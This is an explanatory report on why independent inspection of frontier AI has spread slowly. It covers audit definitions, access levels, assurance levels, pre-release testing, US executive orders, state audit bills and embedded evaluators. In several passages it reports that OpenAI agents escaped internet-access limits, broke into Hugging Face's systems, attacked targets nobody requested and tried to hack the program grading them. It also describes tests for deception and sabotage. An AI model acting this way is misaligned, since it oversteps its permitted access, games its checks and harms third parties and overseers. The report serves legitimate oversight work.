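# Independent Inspection of AI Systems: Why Adoption Has Been Slow and What It Would Require

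## What independent inspection of AI is, and why it may have been slow to spread

Independent inspection of artificial intelligence (AI) is the examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by people whom that company neither employs nor controls and who can see evidence that the public cannot. Other industries have long had similar checks. Regulators approve new medicines and aircraft designs before sale, and outside accountants audit listed companies. AI systems are mostly checked by their developer, the company that builds them, or by their deployer, the organisation that puts them to use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judged that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains do. This gap may close by itself as the technology ages, or it may have causes that time will not remove,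 and someone would then have to supply the missing laws, money or staff.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington, found that people sometimes use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably and sometimes mean quite different things by them. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or describes the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. Verification confirms one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party that provides assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Under ISO 19011, the general standard for auditing management systems, the process must also be "systematic, independent and documented", as quoted by the American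 National Standards Institute (ANSI). So a team that spends a week trying to make a chatbot give instructions for a weapon has evaluated the chatbot. To count as an audit, the work would also have to include comparing the findings with set criteria and reporting a conclusion. The wider term "evaluator" means any outside body that tests models or examines a developer's practices, and "inspection" covers both kinds of work.

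### Who does the inspecting

Standards bodies classify audits by the inspector's relationship to the company. According to ANSI's *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*, an organisation examines itself in a first-party audit, a customer or business partner examines a supplier in a second-party audit, and an independent certification body or a regulator carries out a third-party audit. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) uses the same scheme in its draft guidance.

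Writers on AI have changed the meaning of "second-party audit". *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people working on AI audits, defines a second-party auditor as a contractor hired by the company and a third-party auditor as someone who has no contract with it. By that definition, the accounting firm that audits a listed company's accounts would be a second party. Confusion over the terms has already led to a dispute. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, marketed a study as a "third-party audit" although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Researchers objected in an open letter.

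Bogen takes a more useful approach by asking who controls the inspection. The questions are who decides which systems the inspector sees, what the inspector may ask, and whether the findings are made public, and whether the inspector hopes for more work from the same client. By these criteria, one contractor can be reasonably independent and another not.

By design, a company's internal audit department has little independence from the company, though it checks other teams' work rather than its own. Large companies often describe their risk management as three lines of defence: the people who build a product manage its risks, a compliance or risk team sets rules and oversees those people, and internal auditors check whether the first two lines work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain that the department reports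 directly to the board, which gives it some distance from the managers it examines, and that it should have unrestricted access to internal information. A company may staff the department itself, hire specialists to help, or outsource all the work, but an outside firm would still work for the company's own board. Brundage and colleagues therefore place internal audit below their threshold for independence, and this report does not count it as independent inspection.

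### What an inspector can examine

An inspection may cover a model, a product in use or a whole company. A model is the trained program. A product surrounds the model with other software, such as filters on what goes in and comes out, standing instructions, and tools like web search. An inspection of the company examines who may approve a release, how well the company guards its models against theft, and what staff do when something goes wrong. Gomez and colleagues compared these levels for internal audit, and much of their comparison also applies to outside inspectors. Findings about a model give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they require the scarcest specialists. They also go out of date fastest, because users keep discovering new ways around the model's safeguards. Findings about a company's governance last the longest and cost the least to produce.

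Brundage and colleagues want auditors to focus mainly on the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. For example, a developer may keep tight control of its best-known chatbot while an internal research model runs with wider permissions. It may pass a test and then relax a filter or connect a new tool. It may also secure its public interface but neglect the security of the model's stored weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any safeguards.

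This argument is about developers. For a hospital or an employer, the product's performance in that particular setting matters more, and *Frontier AI Auditing* does not cover companies that only deploy other people's systems. It adds, however, that an audit of a company building on a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the current limit of capability) is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. An inspector in a hospital may therefore depend on access that only the model's developer can grant.

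### How much an inspector can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an inspector can only give a system inputs and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and the intermediate values it computes, and lets the inspector train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. An audit of a company also requires access to staff and records. Brundage and colleagues list staff interviews, board minutes and logs of decisions among the things an auditor might ask for.

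Testers' access to a model determines which tests they can run. A black-box tester has to guess which of a practically endless number of inputs will cause a failure. A white-box tester can calculate how small changes to an input move the model towards failure, and use this to find inputs that nobody would have guessed. Testers who can train the model further can also bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use. Black-box results can also be misleading, because a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

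*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box access and argues that every auditor should have at least that much. Queries are easy to repeat, work whatever the system's internal design, and show how the particular system being audited behaves in practice. The two papers are largely compatible, since black-box access can be the minimum for all audits while rigorous ones require more. Casper and colleagues also describe letting inspectors run any analysis on the model through a controlled interface without being able to copy the weights, which would ease developers' fear of theft. As of December 2025, though, most evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access.

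### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ so much in depth that saying a company "passed an audit" conveys very little. Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give. The last column of the table gives their judgement in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot rule out | Readiness |
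|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems | Achievable; early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; extensive safety documents; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
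| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception through compromised monitoring or hardware | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above; tamper-evident logs; short-notice site visits by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

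The largest step between levels is from taking the company's word to checking it. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says, and the paper acknowledges that some other fields would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and asks staff how they really make decisions. The auditor does not seriously consider that the company may be lying until AAL-3. The paper recommends that every frontier developer meet at least AAL-1 and that the leading few reach AAL-2 soon.

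The scale is a proposal that no regulator or standards body backs, and many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from a market in audits. The dates for the two upper levels also depended on large investments beginning soon. This report uses the scale to show how much further a given inspection could have gone.

### Five explanations for slow adoption

The simplest explanation for the slow spread of inspection is that AI is too new. Inspectors need a record of failures before they know what to look for, insurers need losses before they can set a price, and courts need cases before anyone knows what counts as reasonable care. All of these accumulate only as AI is used. This explanation has some historical support, since Brundage and colleagues point out that many industries acquired rigorous outside oversight only after serious accidents. If it is right,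 inspection will spread as AI systems spend more years in use, and governments can wait.

Another explanation is that the methods for inspecting AI are missing or disputed. Inspectors cannot certify what nobody knows how to measure, and Bogen observes that many proposals for AI audits presume tests and benchmarks that may not exist. Even where methods exist, experts can disagree about them. The lending company Upstart and the monitor examining it for discrimination reached an impasse over how to decide whether a fairer and equally accurate model was available, because they disagreed about how to treat statistical uncertainty. *Who Audits the Auditors?* found that only 7 per cent of the practitioners who responded to its survey used a standardised framework and set of tools. If this explanation is right, inspection should come first to AI systems with a narrow task and an agreed measure of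 error, even if those systems are new, and last to general-purpose models. A law requiring inspection before the measures exist would produce paperwork rather than effective inspection.

Companies may also have good reasons to refuse. An audit takes money and staff time, and a bad result creates a written record that the company knew of a defect. The AI auditor Liz O'Sullivan told the survey that legal teams feel safer not knowing how far their models discriminate. Auditors ranked companies' unwillingness as their biggest obstacle, followed by cost, and 80 per cent of them had recommended changes that the company never made. *Auditing AI*, an essay on how much access an audit requires, predicts that companies will withhold full access because it would give away trade secrets and invite scrutiny of their conduct. The fear of theft is reasonable, since thieves have taken research secrets from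 at least two frontier developers. A developer that agrees to an audit also takes on expense and risk that its less careful rivals avoid.

Brundage and colleagues reply that audits can pay for themselves by winning cautious customers, helping developers get insurance and providing evidence in court. They admit that some developers sell little to such customers and that others may profit in the short run from cutting corners. If incentives are the main cause, companies will accept inspection where a buyer, an insurer or a scandal makes refusal expensive, and they will favour shallow access, confidential reports and inspectors they choose themselves. Google's lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021 is consistent with this. The company argued that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

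One possible reason independent inspection has spread slowly is the absence of any legal duty to undergo it. In the 2022 survey, 75 per cent of respondents described regulation of AI audits as "not or barely present", and 89 per cent agreed that companies act on ethical problems only under public pressure. The sample was small (152 people, of whom 56 had ever taken part in an audit) and mostly American, and the survey predates ChatGPT. Auditors also have an interest in laws that require audits. But the law has been slow to change. In 2025, *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) was still arguing for government-mandated audits by professional auditors. In June 2026, two California legislators were amending bills to set standards for outside assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). That August, *Auditing pitch sparks US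 debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) reported that state and federal lawmakers were still putting the idea forward. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, lists as undecided whether a proposed federal body would have guaranteed access to frontier systems or depend on each laboratory's discretion.

Of the five explanations, the legal one makes the most precise prediction. Inspection should rise sharply when a legal duty takes effect, and the same technology should be inspected more in places that impose one. But the duty must be strong enough to change behaviour. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, notes that New York City's 2021 law on hiring software appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much, and warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI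 companies more than the public.

Finally, there may be too few people able to do the work. A search for the 2022 survey found 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in AI audits, including academics and campaigners. A frontier audit requires knowledge of AI testing, computer security and governance, and sometimes of biological weapons, and many of the people who have it own shares in the companies they would inspect. Small audit firms may also turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits that far exceed their fees. If a shortage of inspectors is holding back adoption, a new legal duty to have systems inspected will lead to queues, rising fees and postponed deadlines. It may also lead to a rush of disingenuous firms selling easy passes, as O'Sullivan feared. Fields that employed inspectors before AI arrived should cope better. Finding qualified inspectors without enough work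 would be strong evidence against this explanation.

These explanations overlap. Few people will train as inspectors while no law or customer demands inspection, and methods improve slowly when nobody pays for them. The recency explanation can still be tested fairly cleanly. If it is correct, older uses of AI should be better inspected than newer ones, and uses of about the same age should be inspected about equally, whatever the country or industry. Age here means years in actual use, since a technique may stay in laboratories for decades. Finding that older uses are better inspected would not settle the matter, because legislatures have also had more time to regulate them. Comparing uses of similar age under different rules is more informative.

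Nine cases allow such comparisons. Six concern AI: the testing of frontier models before release, evaluators working inside AI companies, hiring software in New York, certification under the EU's AI Act, medical AI in American hospitals, and driverless cars in America and Europe. The other three come from older fields: boilers, medicines and aircraft; company accounts; and governments' resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks.

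## Outside testing of frontier models before release

Frontier models have had outside testers almost since they were first sold. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the accompanying report described tests by a team from the Alignment Research Center, a Californian nonprofit. The team tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. This early start weakens the explanation that adoption has been slow because the technology is new. But more than three years later, outside testing is still voluntary in the United States, and most of it is still shallow.

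### From promises to agreements

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that independent experts would help test their systems before release. That November the British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its staff as one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. The American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

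On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from its parent agency NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Developers frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, because testers cannot tell whether a model that refuses a question could have answered it. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where government staff can use knowledge of weapons that private testers lack. The announcement gives no figures for how many problems the evaluations found or how many of those problems companies fixed.

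Private evaluators work alongside the government institutes and usually specialise. Apollo Research, in London, looks mainly for deception, and SecureBio for biological risks. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations done in partnership with developers, from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR also tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without involving their developers, which it could do because they publish the models' weights.

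Developers differ a good deal in how much outside testing they accept. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. They knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. The companies' own incentives and preferences must explain part of the difference, because OpenAI has accepted more testing than Meta even though both build similar products with equally new technology under the same American laws.

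### The executive order of June 2026

The federal government became more interested in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding security flaws in software. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about it. President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 setting up a voluntary government review of such models. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected the draft hours before the ceremony. He signed a reduced version in private on June 2.

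The best-documented difference between the unsigned draft and the final order is the length of the review. *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the draft allowed 90 days and the final order 30. Trump said he refused to sign the draft because of competition with China. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, quotes him as wanting nothing to "get in the way of that lead". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, adds that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. His concern about speed probably applied to the 90-day review, but this is an inference, because he did not single out the review period in the remarks that the two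 reporters quote.

The industry was not united against the draft either. Several companies had planned to send executives to the May signing, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June version.

The order, reproduced in an unofficial copy in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only models with advanced abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers of qualifying models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the models go to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that receive a model early. Public release could come later still, though news reports often described the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no standard that a model must pass, requires no published findings, and expressly rules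 out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing.

The 30 days roughly match what outside testers already had. Brundage and colleagues found that testers had rarely received access more than a few weeks before a launch. A month might be enough for an AAL-1 audit but not for AAL-2. The 90-day draft would have allowed time for something closer to an audit, although extra time alone would not have given the government access to a company's staff and records.

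Some critics feared that the order would do too much. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. This is a reasonable worry about any government inspector, and a reason to want published criteria. *Executive order on “Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security”* (2026), an analysis by the accounting firm EY, reports that other opponents expected voluntary reviews to become mandatory. So far American policy has moved the other way. The news site NOTUS points out that President Biden's 2023 order required information-sharing with the government. Trump repealed many of Biden's AI rules when he returned to office.

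### A typical engagement

An outside test usually begins with a contract. The developer and the evaluator negotiate what to test, what access to give and who may publish the results, and regulators and the public rarely see the terms. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes some of OpenAI's terms for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Testers received early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and the final release candidates. Even the deepest access was through an interface for sending queries, though OpenAI could switch off the safety filters or supply a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also offered not to retain testers' data if they requested this and it was technically feasible.

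A developer that retains the test questions can train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to rule this out.

Outside testers have a few weeks at most, and often only days. Limits on the number of queries slow them down, and some faults in the interface appear only after a test has run for hours. A developer may update the model halfway through, which invalidates the earlier results, or substitute a weaker version when its servers are busy. Testers cannot easily detect either change. They also have far less computing power and fewer staff than the developer's own safety teams.

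The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, distinguishes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) between confirming a developer's results and testing its claims by other methods. To confirm a result, an evaluator may rerun the developer's test with the same prompts and scoring, check whether the test measures what it is supposed to, or review the reasoning that led from the results to the release decision. An evaluator using other methods may give the model long tasks or attack its safeguards, for example by leading it towards a forbidden request over many turns of conversation. Developers can also hire outsiders simply to add expertise that their own teams lack.

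Choosing what to measure is often harder than running the test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A high score could mean that the model would be dangerous in a real attack, or only that it is good at puzzles. An evaluator has to decide which is true before comparing the score with the thresholds in the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which abilities call for stronger safeguards.

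Developers usually have a chance to comment before outside evaluators publish their findings, and may also have the right to approve the text. METR disclosed in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve it, because METR had seen sensitive information. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5 let evaluators publish without approval after release if they ran their tests independently on the deployed model, but any capable customer can test a deployed model. Developers have the most influence over findings that depend on special access.

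Most results reach the public through the developer's system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Some cards name the evaluators and link to their reports. Others mention outside testing only in general terms, and Google DeepMind typically does not name its outside testers. When a card does not name the testers, readers cannot ask them what they were unable to examine.

The tests also cover only part of what could go wrong. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders with privileged access mostly measured what models could do, and increasingly what they tended to do, with an emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Few examined whether a company could detect misuse spread across several accounts, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. Even the deepest assessments relied on little more than queries, some internal documents,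 the model's written reasoning, a single staff interview and the company's private assurances.

Some outside reviews went further. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also used private statements from OpenAI about the abilities it expected of future models. Even this work reveals little about what happens inside a company before a model reaches outside testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI models that got around limits on internet access during internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This limited visibility is the main argument for placing evaluators inside developers.

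Evaluators' independence is another weakness. They get their money from a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, and a group that publishes a damaging report may not get the next model. That risk can affect what an evaluator writes even if no one threatens it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. An evaluator that refuses money from developers is still open to that complaint if most of its other donors share one outlook.

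### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a good test achieves little if the developer ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the most systematic study of whether developers act on outside tests. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

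The researchers then classed a finding as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks, which left 211 findings. They judged the companies' responses to the 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. The mitigation also had to be proportionate to the risk.

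By this standard, 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent) had no adequate public response. The researchers also documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 per cent figure reflects only the public record, so the true share of findings that companies ignored may be much lower. A company that quietly repaired a fault, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Private contracts and fear of bad publicity encourage such silence. Brundage and colleagues, including Casper, cite tests by the British and American institutes that found problems which developers fixed before release. Companies had also had little time by November to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. Since the sample includes academic work on public products, the result is better evidence about outside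 evaluation in general than about pre-release testing.

Other omissions could make the record look too good. The study covers only published reports, so it misses any adverse findings kept private under contract. Some documented mitigations may also have failed, since a company's announcement does not show that the fix worked. Outsiders cannot tell a developer that fixes problems privately from one that does nothing. The study recommends formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in fields such as transport and finance. Casper has long argued for deeper inspection, but this recommendation would be sensible even if most companies had acted on the findings.

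### Why developers limit inspection

Developers accept outside testing in some cases. The Frontier Model Forum considers it most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold for dangerous abilities, when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is so specialised or secret that the developer lacks the expertise. For a model far below the thresholds, it suggests that targeted checks to confirm the developer's own tests may be enough. This is a sensible way to ration scarce evaluators, but the developer's own tests determine how close a model is to a threshold, so a company that underestimates its model's abilities will also order too little outside testing. A brief independent check of every frontier model would reduce this risk without requiring a full examination each time.

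Security is a common reason for limiting access. Criminals would want a helpful-only model, and a small nonprofit evaluator that holds one may be easier to break into than a large developer. The Forum wants evaluators to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. That condition is fair, and it justifies secure rooms and controlled interfaces. It is a much weaker reason for short testing periods or tight query limits, which don't make the weights any safer.

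Companies also worry about trade secrets. The Forum would give evaluators only the information they need, and would protect training data and weights in particular. But AI companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They could show the most sensitive documents to a few evaluators on their own premises. In a related arrangement, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and then said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, without revealing the redacted material.

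Trump's objection about speed has some merit, because developers change their products constantly and a full outside review of every change would be unworkable. Brundage and colleagues accept this and propose thorough reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra checks after major releases or serious incidents. Evaluators could do much of that work before a new model is ready. A developer could also give them earlier checkpoints, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, though the evaluators would still have to repeat the important tests on the final version.

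Outside testing takes money and the time of engineers who must answer evaluators' questions. The Forum notes that repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of computing power. Evaluators can save much of it by repeating only the tests whose results were surprising or close to a threshold, which the Forum says is the more common practice. Testing will still place some burden on developers that less careful rivals can avoid, but that is a better reason to require the same inspection of every frontier developer than to let each choose.

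The most serious objection is that the tests are unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. Small changes to a prompt can alter the result, and the same prompt can produce different answers when repeated. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations prompted models as a chatbot user would. Such tests can miss what a model does as an agent that uses tools over many steps. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports widespread questions about the state of the science.

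A failure to find a dangerous ability is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent, and a law that treated one test as a certificate of safety would mislead people. But developers' own tests have many of the same faults, so this unreliability is no reason to prefer internal testing. Developers also cause some of it when they allow too little time or change the model during a test. More access would remove those errors, though it would not settle what a test should measure.

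### Audit duties in state bills

Legislators have tried to replace this discretion with a legal requirement. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, went furthest. Its final text would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance with the bill's safety rules, and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic decided after late amendments that it would probably do more good than harm. The debate was mostly about liability and the effect on innovation, and less about the audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how they are used.

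Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder. A version from the summer of 2025 would have required yearly independent audits of large developers starting in 2030, giving auditors several years to prepare. Technology companies had opposed such requirements as too burdensome, and legislators removed the clause in September 2025, shortly before they passed the bill. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. The law that Newsom signed requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by disclosing that no outsider was involved.

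New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in early 2025 that required a yearly independent audit. The legislature passed a version without the audit requirement in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Lawmakers in both states demanded less in 2025 than in 2024, even though models had become more capable. If they had only been waiting for the technology to mature, they should have demanded more. The removal of the audit clauses fits better with the companies' resistance, and perhaps with doubts about whether enough auditors existed. Without those clauses, no legal duty to undergo audits has taken effect in America, so frontier testing there cannot show what such a duty would achieve. The European Union's code of practice does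 ask its signatories for outside evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators.

In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require third-party audits of frontier developers. It would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. EY thought any sweeping federal AI law was unlikely to pass in 2026.

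According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI held talks in September about an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. The talks followed an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed an AI counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Most brokerage firms are legally required to join that authority before they can deal with the public, and a federal agency supervises its work. Unless the new body had similar legal backing, a developer could leave as soon as a test was likely to delay a release.

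## Evaluators working inside AI companies since September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for an extended period, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. Before September 2026 outsiders had done this at frontier developers only twice, and briefly. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. It also reports that they had so much material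 that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### The pledges and the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that their access would be permanent. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

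Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support for the idea.

The White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and a voluntary accord with the industry on September 29. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. Among other things, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord gave no dates. A government task force oversees the accord, and *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in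 mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators, with less access and narrower rights to publish, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings).

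### Why the companies moved so quickly

The break-in at Hugging Face probably did the most to change minds. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the finished model could have caught this, and that outsiders must be present much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every copy in use and how staff respond to a warning.

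Another of Amodei's reasons was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic. As that continues, more of the risk arises inside AI companies before there is a product to test.

The companies also had self-interested motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. OpenAI's models had caused the summer's best-known incident, so Altman would have looked bad if he had refused what a rival had just offered. Voluntary inspection may also have appealed to companies that hoped to avoid a law. That motive fits Amodei less well, because his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposes principles for AI legislation.

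This evidence counts against the recency explanation. After years of mostly shallow outside testing, Anthropic went from a pledge to a working team in about five weeks. METR had shown in March that the method worked, but the companies were unwilling to allow such inspection until a scandal. A defender of the explanation could answer that autonomous agents are much newer than chatbots, and that inspection came soon after agents did visible damage. I would accept both points, but they give governments little reason to wait, because it took an accident to produce the change.

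### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The agreements differ a good deal in what they allow. Anthropic gives six METR staff members access similar to an employee's, cannot veto their reports, and can require only narrow redactions. OpenAI negotiated a separate, more limited scope with each assessor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's.

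Payment varies too. Transluce takes no fee. Apollo's general policy is to ask developers for a fair market price and refuse any payment that depends on the results (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
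|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | A team whose members OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; the models' raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
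| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| Redaction | Narrow | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Payment | No shares in Anthropic and no financial dependence on it | Apollo's usual policy is a market-rate fee | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |

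METR's work at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

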